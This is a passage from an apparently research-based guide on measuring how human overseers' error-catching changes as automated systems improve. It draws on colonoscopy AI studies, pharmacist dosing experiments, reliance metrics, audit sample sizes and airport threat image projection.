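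| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss once they no longer had AI, and a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely among the experienced ones. The two results are compatible if doctors look less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover when they stop using it. That would be overreliance without lasting loss of skill. But a Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who worked both with and without AI over three years. In examinations without AI, those with high initial detection rates kept improving and those with low rates showed no significant change, though ordinary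 learning over three years could have hidden a small loss.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, propose that doctors may shift their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating. They also compared it with aviation, where they say excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declines after they use AI. For now, the Polish result is a reason to run better trials, but it would be a mistake to treat the fall of 6 percentage points as an established effect of AI.

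#### When the AI gives no prompt

The Polish comparison concerns days when the AI was off, but an overseer's miss rate depends on what happens when the AI is on and fails to mark a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 mammography experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman that comes closer to this situation. Readers were significantly worse at detecting cancers when they expected computer support, which suggests they searched less thoroughly because they counted on a prompt.

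As with other diagnostic aids, people who search less thoroughly can still do better overall if the AI misses little. But patients lose out if their lesions are of a kind the AI seldom marks. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's cues may miss such lesions. They are particularly concerned about serrated polyps, which can also become cancerous. The Polish study's main result excluded the most relevant type, sessile serrated lesions, so it would not have revealed this harm.

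#### Detection and harm

Finding fewer adenomas matters only if some of the missed ones would have become dangerous. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI hardly changed, from 0.062 before AI was introduced to 0.063 after, but the study was too small to rule out a rise or fall of about half. The benefits of AI are also uncertain. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were mostly tiny, and they found about as many advanced ones without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that computer-aided detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. It is therefore unknown whether computer-aided detection has reduced total harm.

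### What field data can show

Large databases don't solve the problem if other things change at the same time as AI use. HMP Global Learning Network reports an analysis of American health records that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, after AI had begun to spread. The later patients had significantly fewer cancers between 6 and 36 months after the examination. But the analysis compared two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI. The recorded adenoma detection rate also doubled, from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent. Both figures are very low, since the Polish doctors found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients. The American records must have missed most adenomas in both periods, so better record-keeping could explain part of the increase.

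Even with accurate totals, it is uncertain how overseers responded to better automation. Suppose a hospital group's dosing software improves tenfold over five years, and harm from its errors falls by 60 per cent. If the number of prescriptions and the average harm per escaped error stayed the same, pharmacists' miss rate must have quadrupled, which gives an elasticity of 0.6. If the group also doubled its use of the software, the miss rate only doubled, and the elasticity is 0.3. If it improved training as well, the pharmacists may have relaxed more than the doubled miss rate suggests, because the training offset part of the effect. The group knows that harm fell by 60 per cent under all these changes together, but it can't use that figure to predict the effect of the next upgrade alone.

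Field data are more informative when only one thing changes. The Polish clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the same doctors worked with and without it in the same months. This gives a fair estimate of what the AI adds on a given day, but it can't reveal a change in the doctors' habits that affects both kinds of day. To detect that, the clinics would have needed to compare these doctors with similar colleagues who had never used the AI.

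## Running an experiment that measures the trade-off

An experimenter can change a system's failure rate while keeping everything else the same, which insurers and airlines could not do. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a more accurate dosing program would let fewer wrong doses reach patients. It could ask pharmacists to check the doses a program proposes for simulated prescriptions, and vary how often the program is wrong.

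### The outcome and the groups

The hospital should decide what to measure before it collects any data. For each group, it needs the number of wrong doses left when the pharmacist has finished and the time she spent. Lijo recommends a blind audit, in which an auditor examines the finished work without knowing which group produced it. The audit has to cover every group. If the auditor misses the same share of errors in each group, the differences will look smaller than they are, but this can't create a false difference. A false difference could appear if the auditor is better at spotting some kinds of error than others and the groups make different kinds.

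The experiment needs three sorts of comparison:

- pharmacists working without the program
- the program's proposed doses, with nobody checking them
- pharmacists working with the program at three or more failure rates

A group of pharmacists working without the program shows whether it helps at all. The program's unchecked doses give its true failure rate on these prescriptions and show what the pharmacists add. But a system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet one required 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent to reach the same reliability target. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for evaluating the person and the system together, including whether they tend to fail on the same cases.

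With only two failure rates, the experiment could miss a reversal at a rate in between, like the one in the earlier pharmacy example.

### Experience before the failures that count

Participants need time to get used to the program before the hospital measures what they miss. Anthis and colleagues separated these phases in their study of diagram tools. Their participants first predicted whether each of ten attempts would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct guess, and then saw a summary of the results. During the later bidding, they did not see the results of their own prompts, so their opinion of the tool could not change during the measurement.

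Ten examples are enough to show that a tool fails half the time, but not that it fails once in a hundred. Even after 100 practice prescriptions at a 1 per cent failure rate, 37 per cent of pharmacists would have seen no error. The hospital could leave the number of errors to chance, as in real use, and record how many each pharmacist saw. Or it could show everyone in a group the same number, which would make their practice more uniform but less realistic.

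In the measured phase, every group should face the same wrong doses at the same points. Otherwise the better program's errors might also be subtler, and pharmacists would miss more of them even if they checked just as carefully. Using the same errors isolates the pharmacists' response to the failure rate. To predict the effect of a particular upgrade, the hospital should also test the errors the new version makes.

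### Many failures per person or one

The hardest choice is how many failures each participant should face in the measured phase. If each person faces many, the experiment needs fewer participants. Foroughi and colleagues could compare three reliability levels with 96 people because each person monitored all three displays and met repeated failures. But every failure a participant notices is a warning to watch more closely. If ten of the next 20 doses are wrong, pharmacists in every group will soon realise that the program is unreliable, whatever they learned during practice.

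With one failure per person, the miss rate describes people who have had no such warning. *Near-Perfect Automation* came close to this, with one miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes. The drawback is that each participant provides a single yes-or-no result. To compare miss rates of m₀ and m₁, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₀(1 − m₀) + m₁(1 − m₁)] / (m₁ − m₀)²

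The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For miss rates of 40 and 60 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48/0.04, or about 95 people per group. For 45 and 55 per cent, it gives about 390.

If each pharmacist checks 200 prescriptions at a minute each before the wrong dose appears, three groups of 95 pharmacists will work 950 hours to produce 285 results. Showing each pharmacist ten wrong doses instead of one would reduce the number of people needed, but not tenfold, because a careless pharmacist tends to miss several. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results, ten results from that person provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent results. With ρ at 0.2, that is about 3.6, so 27 people per group would be enough.

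A reasonable compromise is to start with one unexpected failure and follow it with several more. The hospital should analyse the first failure separately, since it best represents how people respond to a failure after a long quiet period. The later ones show how quickly people become careful again.

### Separating overtrust from sensible low checking

Pharmacists may miss more errors from a better program because they overestimate its reliability, or because they know the failure rate and have decided that checking isn't worth the time. Lijo suggests that experimenters could separate these explanations by telling participants the error rate or by varying the stakes. The hospital can do both by telling half the pharmacists the true rate at each failure rate and letting the others learn from experience. Within each half, some pharmacists lose a small sum for every error they miss and others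 lose a larger sum.

Participants must also give something up to check, or they may check everything. Suppose a full check catches every error but takes a minute, and the pharmacist could earn 20 cents in that minute doing other work. The table shows how much she can expect to lose per prescription if she doesn't check.

| Failure rate | Loses $2 per missed error | Loses $10 per missed error |
|---|---|---|
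| 20% | 40 cents: check | $2.00: check |
| 5% | 10 cents: don't check | 50 cents: check |
| 1% | 2 cents: don't check | 10 cents: don't check |

The 5 per cent row is the most informative because the best choice there depends on the stakes. When pharmacists lose $10 per error, those told the rate may check while those left to learn it don't. In that case, the second group probably overtrusts the program. If neither group checks, not knowing the rate doesn't explain it, though those told the rate may not believe the figure. Pharmacists who lose only $2 per error and don't check are making a sensible choice for themselves, even if a real patient would want them to check.

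Raising the stakes helps to show whether a pharmacist is choosing not to check or is unable to keep concentrating. It does not reveal overtrust by itself, because a pharmacist who overtrusts the program may still check more when an error has worse consequences. The hospital can measure her beliefs more directly by asking her at the end how many of the next 100 doses she expects to be wrong, and paying her for an accurate answer. Asking earlier might prompt her to check.

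Three failure rates, two levels of information and two levels of stakes make twelve groups. With 24 people per group, each failure rate has 96 people. That is enough to detect a difference between average miss rates of 40 and 60 per cent, but not to tell whether knowing the failure rate changes that difference. Comparing two differences with the same precision takes about four times as many people.

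### Measures of overreliance

The product q × m measures how many failures escape, but not whether people relied on the system too much. Researchers commonly measure overreliance by how often people agree with wrong advice, but this can mislead when the system is better than the person. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a pharmacist accepts nine of its ten errors and overrides four of its correct answers. Nine of her 13 mistakes look like overreliance, yet she would have made only ten by accepting every answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in earlier studies in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

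Some people who agree with an AI's wrong answer would have reached it alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) therefore counts overreliance only when people who were right at first adopt wrong advice. In its question-answering experiment, this happened in 1.7 per cent of the cases where people were initially right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead compares people with and without AI help, separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The paper takes this as a sign of overreliance, but a failure to improve is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy.

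#### Appropriate-reliance scores

Scores for appropriate reliance reflect good uses of advice as well as bad ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

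Experimenters should report how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a combined score can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the overall share of appropriate decisions. People followed correct advice more often (74.6 per cent of cases with explanations, 69.9 without), but they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7 per cent with explanations, 40.0 without).

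A combined score is particularly misleading when the failure rate changes, because it can rise even if people are no better at using the system. Suppose people follow 70 per cent of correct advice and override 40 per cent of wrong advice. If the system is wrong 30 per cent of the time, they respond appropriately in 61 per cent of cases. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same behaviour is appropriate in 68.5 per cent of cases.

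Asking people for their own answers first also changes the behaviour being studied. A pharmacist who has to write down her own dose before she sees the program's can no longer skim, so the hospital can't observe the skimming it wants to study. The hospital could collect first answers from a separate group, but it would then learn only how often similar pharmacists are right without the program, not whether a particular pharmacist changed her mind.

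#### The decision-theoretic benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Overreliance means going with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They then measure how much each kind of mistake reduces accuracy or another payoff.

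Suppose a pharmacist and a program disagree on 100 prescriptions, and one of them is right each time. For adults, the program is right in 54 of 60 cases. For children, it is right in only 12 of 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the program for adults and the pharmacist for children, and gets 54 + 28 = 82 right. Always following the program gets 66 right, compared with 34 for always following the pharmacist.

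The real pharmacist follows the program 80 times, on 50 adult doses and 30 children's doses, and can expect to get 62 right. If she still followed it 80 times but chose the best cases, she would get 74 right. She gets 20 fewer right than the ideal. Of those, 8 are *reliance loss*, from following the program too often, and 12 are *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 16, the difference in correct decisions between the ideal and the better simple policy, which makes experiments with different payoffs comparable.

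The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. A warning to trust the program less could recover at most 8 decisions, while help in recognising the cases it handles badly could recover the other 12. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people over-relied on the AI but lost little by it, and that most of the loss came from failing to tell when to rely on it.

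The benchmark also requires the person's own answer to every case but doesn't count the effort of producing it, so it can't show whether an overseer was right to save time. It is also hard to calculate when every case is different, because an ideal fitted to the data will overstate the performance possible on new cases. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower bound.

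#### The sufficient-statistic method

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to predict the effect of an upgrade without testing people on the new system. Their participants judged whether statements were true, with help from an AI that gave the probability that each was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent were true. V(x) is the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives a probability of x. People's overall accuracy with an AI is the average of V(x) over the probabilities it gives. A better AI gives more probabilities near 0 and 1, so the experimenter can predict people's accuracy with it by averaging the same V(x) over the new probabilities.

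In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, they were right 62 per cent of the time. But when it gave less than 33 or more than 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 50 per cent. The second stage tested five ways of dividing the work and sharing the AI's estimates, and accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

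Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced the original AI, GPT-4o. The AI's own error rate would fall by about half, from 26.7 to 13.6 per cent, but the error rate of people using it would fall by only about a third, from 25.9 to 17.0 per cent. People using the new AI would therefore make more errors than it would make alone, whereas people using GPT-4o made slightly fewer. This is a prediction, since nobody in the experiment used the new AI.

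The prediction assumes that people respond to a probability in the same way whichever AI gives it. If months of using an excellent AI make them check less even when it gives a probability of 60 per cent, V changes and the prediction will be too optimistic. A reliability gain might cause this kind of complacency. An experimenter can test for it by giving two groups AIs that differ in how certain they are about most statements, and comparing the groups on statements with the same stated probability. The method also needs a calibrated probability for each case, which a program that only proposes a dose doesn't provide.

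### The break-even cost of an escaped failure

None of these measures shows whether the time saved is worth the extra failures that escape. For that, the hospital can use Lijo's break-even cost, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra escaped failures. In the earlier example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more failures in every 100 tasks, so the break-even cost is 1,800 minutes divided by three, or 600 minutes per failure. If each extra failure takes 400 minutes to fix, people save 600 minutes overall per 100 tasks. If each takes 900 minutes, they lose 900 minutes overall. The hospital can use the same formula to compare two versions of its program. It doesn't need the formula if the new version both saves time and lets through fewer failures. If the new version takes longer but lets through fewer failures, it is worthwhile only when each failure takes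 more time to fix than the break-even cost.

Lijo also applied the formula to an experiment in which consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting were right 60.0 per cent of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so using GPT-4 would break even if each extra wrong answer did as much harm as losing about 47 minutes of work. A wrong answer to a client would usually do far more harm than that.

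The break-even cost can be very uncertain when escaped failures are rare. Suppose each group completes 1,000 tasks, and 2 per cent end with an error in one group and 5 per cent in the other. The increase is 3 errors per 100 tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. If 18 minutes are saved per task, the estimated break-even cost is 600 minutes per error, but it could be anywhere from about 390 to 1,290. A hospital that reported only the 600-minute estimate would make the decision look easier than it is.

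Experimenters should calculate the time saved from the average minutes per task in each group, because an average of percentage changes gives short tasks as much weight as long ones. Lijo reanalysed 246 programming tasks from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that AI slowed developers by 19 per cent on a typical-task measure but by 24 per cent in total hours.

### Estimating the elasticity

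With one failure per person, let x₀ and x₁ be the number of people who missed it, out of n₀ and n₁ in the two groups. The hospital can put the miss rates m₀ = x₀/n₀ and m₁ = x₁/n₁ into the earlier formula for the average elasticity, ln(m₁/m₀) / ln(q₀/q₁). The standard error of the result is approximately

√(1/x₀ − 1/n₀ + 1/x₁ − 1/n₁) / ln(q₀/q₁)

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table gives three invented results, with 95 people in each group.

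| Failure rates compared | Missed it with the worse program | Missed it with the better program | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 38 | 57 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| 2% and 1% | 38 | 57 | 0.58 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| 10% and 1% | 5 | 57 | 1.06 | 0.68 to 1.43 |

In the top row, the whole interval is well below 1, so the upgrade reduces escaped failures, but by less than the full tenfold. The middle row has the same number of misses, but the failure rate only halves, so a loss can't quite be ruled out. Widely spaced failure rates therefore give a more precise estimate, but they can hide a reversal between them. With three failure rates, the hospital should calculate a separate elasticity for each step as well as the average.

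The bottom row describes very careful pharmacists, for whom a reversal is most plausible. The estimate is above 1, but the interval extends far below it because only five people missed the error with the worse program. If the miss rates stayed the same, the hospital would need more than 4,000 people per group for the interval to exclude 1. An experiment of ordinary size can detect or rule out a large reversal, but it can't distinguish a small loss from a small gain. If nobody in a group misses the error, the formula doesn't work, and the hospital can report only a limit on the miss rate.

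When each person experiences several failures, the standard error has to allow for differences between people. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each, and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effect on time. The intervals contained the true effect in only 88 per cent of studies when he treated the tasks as independent, and in 91 per cent when he resampled whole workers. They contained it in 95 per cent when he used a method that leaves out one worker at a time.

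### Common faults

A trust questionnaire can help to explain people's behaviour, but it can't replace the miss rate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust and reliance don't rise and fall together in a simple way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice. Some experimenters nevertheless treat questionnaire answers as a measure of reliance. A study has this fault if it draws a conclusion about overreliance without having recorded what people checked or missed.

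An experiment may also use failure rates far from those in real use. Suppose it compares systems that fail on 30 and 5 per cent of tasks, but the hospital's program will fail on 0.1 per cent. The hospital would have to assume that the trend found over a sixfold fall in the failure rate continues through a further fiftyfold fall. One warning sign is that participants see a failure every few minutes when real overseers would wait days for one.

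The wording of a program's description can vary along with its reliability, as it did in Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment. The hospital should describe every version with the same sentence and change only the number. If it can't, it should add a group that uses the worse program but is given the better one's description.

Other faults show up in the results:

- If pharmacists without the program miss more of the errors assigned to one group than another, those errors are harder. The difference between the groups with the program may then have nothing to do with reliability.
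- If nearly everyone checks everything in every group, checking was probably too cheap.
- If people catch planted errors much more often than natural ones, the planted errors are too obvious. In Lijo's test, AI reviewers caught 89 per cent of wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds.
- If the interval for the elasticity includes both 0 and 1, the experiment was too small to answer the question. A report that the failure rate had "no significant effect" on the miss rate would then be true but useless to the hospital.

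## Measuring the trade-off in a system already in use

Once a hospital has installed its dosing program, it can still measure how many wrong doses get past its pharmacists, though it can't set the program's failure rate as an experimenter would. The incident reports it already keeps are a poor guide because they leave out most of the errors that pharmacists catch. Ten reports in a year could come from a program that made ten errors or from one that made a thousand.

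A fall in overrides is ambiguous too, as it was for Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose the old program got 100 doses wrong in 10,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists overrode 90 of them. After an upgrade, they override nine. If the new version makes ten errors, the pharmacists are as careful as before and one wrong dose reaches a patient. If it makes 40, they miss more than three quarters of the errors, and 31 wrong doses reach patients, up from ten before the upgrade.

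Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay constant, and for reviewers who disagree with an AI agent less and less often. These signs are easy to collect, but both would also appear if an overseer sensibly checked less because the system had improved. A less ambiguous sign, which they also suggest, is review time that doesn't rise with the complexity of the work. A pharmacist who spends no longer on a newborn's morphine than on vitamin tablets probably isn't checking the morphine closely.

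### What to measure

The hospital needs three kinds of data. It should start collecting them before it installs a new version, because it can't reconstruct the old miss rate afterwards.

- A second pharmacist independently checks a random sample of the doses that the first one accepted. The share that are wrong estimates the rate of escaped failures, q × m.
- The software occasionally shows a wrong dose on purpose and records whether the pharmacist catches it. The share she misses estimates the miss rate, m.
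- The software logs how long she spends on each prescription and which doses she overrides. Somebody later checks which overrides were right.

A hospital can estimate the miss rate from the audit and the overrides, but the estimate may be very imprecise. Suppose pharmacists override 40 of 10,000 doses, and 30 of those overrides turn out to be right. An audit of 1,000 accepted doses finds two wrong, which implies about 20 among all the accepted doses. The program then made about 50 errors, and the pharmacists missed about 40 per cent of them. Because the audit found only two errors, the 95 per cent interval for the number missed runs from 2 to 72, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 7 to 71 per cent. Seeding gives a better estimate because the hospital decides how many failures the pharmacists face.

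The audit sample must be random and must include outputs that nobody looked at. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for submarines in which an AI handles routine security alerts by itself when the crew are busy. They haven't tested the design, but it keeps a record of every such alert, which auditors would need in order to draw a sample later.

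An auditor is an overseer too, so she may also miss more errors when they are rare. The hospital can test her by slipping known errors into the audit sample. If she finds 70 per cent of these and also finds seven real wrong doses, the sample probably contained about ten real ones.

### How many outputs to audit

Audits of a good system often find nothing, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent audits are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

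p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 100 clean audits, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The table shows how quickly the auditing time grows at two minutes per audit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.85% | 352 | 12 hours |
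| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

The 0.85 per cent row is the threshold from Lijo's example, below which checking isn't worthwhile. To claim that a program needs no overseer, the hospital has to audit the doses as the program proposed them, before any corrections by a pharmacist. An audit of accepted doses would credit the program with the pharmacist's corrections.

Even a very good system can fail this test. One that is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time has about a quarter of the allowed error rate, but only an even chance of 352 clean audits in a row. The hospital can allow one failure if it decides to in advance and runs 558 audits. It should not restart the test after each failure until it gets a clean run, because repeated attempts make a system more likely to pass by luck. A system that fails exactly 0.85 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing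 one attempt, but a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

The calculation also assumes that the audits are independent. In Lijo's test of AI reviewers, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 2.1 per cent. A full check became worthwhile at 4.5 per cent, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. He calls the calculation generous, because the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of company accounts. If the model tends to get all the briefs on a set of accounts right or all of them wrong, the sample is worth little more than 20 independent audits, and the limit is closer to 14 per cent.

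Comparing two versions by audit alone is even harder. Suppose an upgrade cuts escaped errors from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 prescriptions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, the hospital would need to audit about 47,000 accepted doses with each version.

### How many failures to seed

Estimating the failure rate and the miss rate separately is easier. The hospital can find the failure rate by running both versions on past prescriptions for which it knows the right dose, and then use seeded failures to find the miss rate with each version. Suppose the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent while the miss rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Testing both versions on about 30,000 past prescriptions, and using about 400 seeded failures with each version, would give the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A computer can compare the doses with the right ones,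 so nobody has to audit them by hand.

A rough estimate of the miss rate takes about 100 seeded errors. If pharmacists miss 30 of 100, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 21 to 39 per cent. If they miss 6 of 20, it runs from about 10 to 50 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. Detecting a change in the miss rate can take more seeded errors. The next table applies the earlier formula for comparing two groups, again with 80 per cent power.

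| Miss rate with the old version | Miss rate with the new version | Seeded errors needed with each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 30% | 60 |

As in the experiment, 20 errors shown to one pharmacist provide less evidence than 20 shown to different pharmacists. The hospital can reduce this problem by comparing each pharmacist with herself before and after the upgrade.

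The audit then checks the seeding. If the new version fails on 0.1 per cent of prescriptions and pharmacists miss half of the seeded errors, about 5 accepted doses in 10,000 should be wrong, so an audit of 3,000 accepted doses should find one or two. If it finds eight, the seeded errors are probably easier to spot than the program's own errors.

### Threat image projection

Seeding is most developed in airport baggage screening, where it is called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of seeding back to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

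Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, report that airports project fake threats into the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fake removed. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag itself. The machine's records give the *hit rate*, the share of fakes the screener found (one minus the miss rate).

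Most of these screeners do the searching for weapons themselves, so their hit rates don't measure how well people oversee an automated system. The machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not detect explosives automatically. Maguire and Dunn's evaluation of projection for the US Federal Aviation Administration is closer to the pharmacist's situation because it used the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically.

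Regulators use the scores to decide who needs more training. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires each screener to be evaluated every six months. Where projection serves as on-the-job training, it also requires a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threats. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Aviation Security* (2016) that US airport security directors must review the scores monthly and retrain anyone below a secret target. Buser and colleagues add that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

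#### What the scores measure

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' hit rates on the fakes with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fakes also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the hit rate. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. Hit rates on fakes can therefore show whether detection is getting better or worse, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

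The same would be true in the pharmacy if seeded errors were easier to spot than natural ones. If pharmacists miss 10 per cent of seeded errors and 20 per cent of natural ones, the hospital will underestimate escaped errors by half. It can still estimate the elasticity correctly if natural errors remain twice as likely to be missed after the upgrade, because the elasticity depends only on the ratio of the miss rates before and after the upgrade.

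Scoring an individual screener reliably takes many fakes. In Buser and colleagues' data, a screener had to see 125 in half a year, on average, before 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. Reaching 80 per cent, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, took 214. These numbers rose over the four years because screeners found more of the fakes, until many had scores close to the maximum. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

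If an airport replaces easy images with harder ones, a later fall in the hit rate may only mean that the new images are harder. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends taking image difficulty into account. A hospital could instead randomly split a large set of wrong doses in half, and use one half before the upgrade and the other after it. It should also spread the wrong doses over the shift in the same way both times. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which the hit rate under high workload began to fall after only ten minutes.

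GAO found that nearly 14 per cent of American airports submitted no projection data in 2013. Officials blamed new X-ray machines with incompatible software, which kept projection switched off for an extended period. The airports therefore lost their measure of screeners' performance during a change of equipment, when a comparison would have been most useful. Covert tests were also less reliable when local staff ran them. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, probably because they had sometimes recognised the local testers.

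### The risks of seeding

Overseers may learn to recognise the fakes. A screener who looks for flaws in the image could score well on fakes and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. They thought 34 per cent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats added to a bag.

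The hospital can make its fakes realistic by reusing errors that the program has made. If it takes them all from the pharmacists' overrides, it will have only errors that somebody caught, so it should add errors that pharmacists missed and an audit later found.

Seeding also raises how often people see the system fail, which may change how carefully they check. After the pharmacy's first upgrade, a pharmacist sees a wrong dose only every other day. If the hospital seeds 1 per cent of prescriptions, she sees another five wrong doses every day, and the program seems to make eleven times as many errors as it does. Airports want this effect because it helps to keep screeners alert, but in a pharmacy that doesn't normally seed errors, it would make the measured miss rate too low.

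Seeding fakes at a lower rate across more people reduces the distortion. If a hospital group with 20 pharmacists seeds one fake per 2,000 prescriptions, each pharmacist sees a fake only every four days, but the group collects 100 results in 20 working days. To check for remaining distortion, it can seed fakes at different rates for two sets of pharmacists and compare their miss rates.

Immediately telling people whether an error was fake can mislead them in another way. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it didn't add one. A pharmacist might likewise stop worrying about an odd dose when the software confirms that it isn't a test.

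Unlike a fake gun on a screen, a seeded wrong dose can harm a patient if the software fails to withdraw it. The software should hold back every seeded prescription until the pharmacist has checked the correct dose, whether or not she caught the fake. The hospital group would seed about 1,250 errors a year. If pharmacists missed half of them and this safeguard failed once in 1,000 times, about 0.6 seeded wrong doses a year would reach patients, compared with about 1,250 from the program's own errors. Some failures are too dangerous to seed. A company can't make a car run a stop sign on a public road to see whether the driver brakes, so it has to use a simulator or a test track.

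Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal. A pharmacist whose pay depends on catching seeded errors has a reason to look for signs that an error was planted. The hospital can avoid some of this by reporting results only for groups. Group results also require fewer seeded errors per person than individual scores do.

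### Releasing a new version in stages

The hospital group can separate the effect of an upgrade from other changes by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its pharmacies while the others keep the old one. Suppose the miss rate rises from 20 to 45 per cent in the upgraded pharmacies, and from 20 to 30 per cent in the others because a flu outbreak has made everyone busier. The upgrade then accounts for about 15 points of the 25-point rise. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group of this kind.

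Assigning whole pharmacies is better than assigning individual pharmacists, because colleagues cover for one another and may pick up each other's habits. But a few pharmacies can differ by chance, however many prescriptions each one fills. With only two pharmacies in each half, one new manager could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the upgrade.

#### Changes in the mix of tasks

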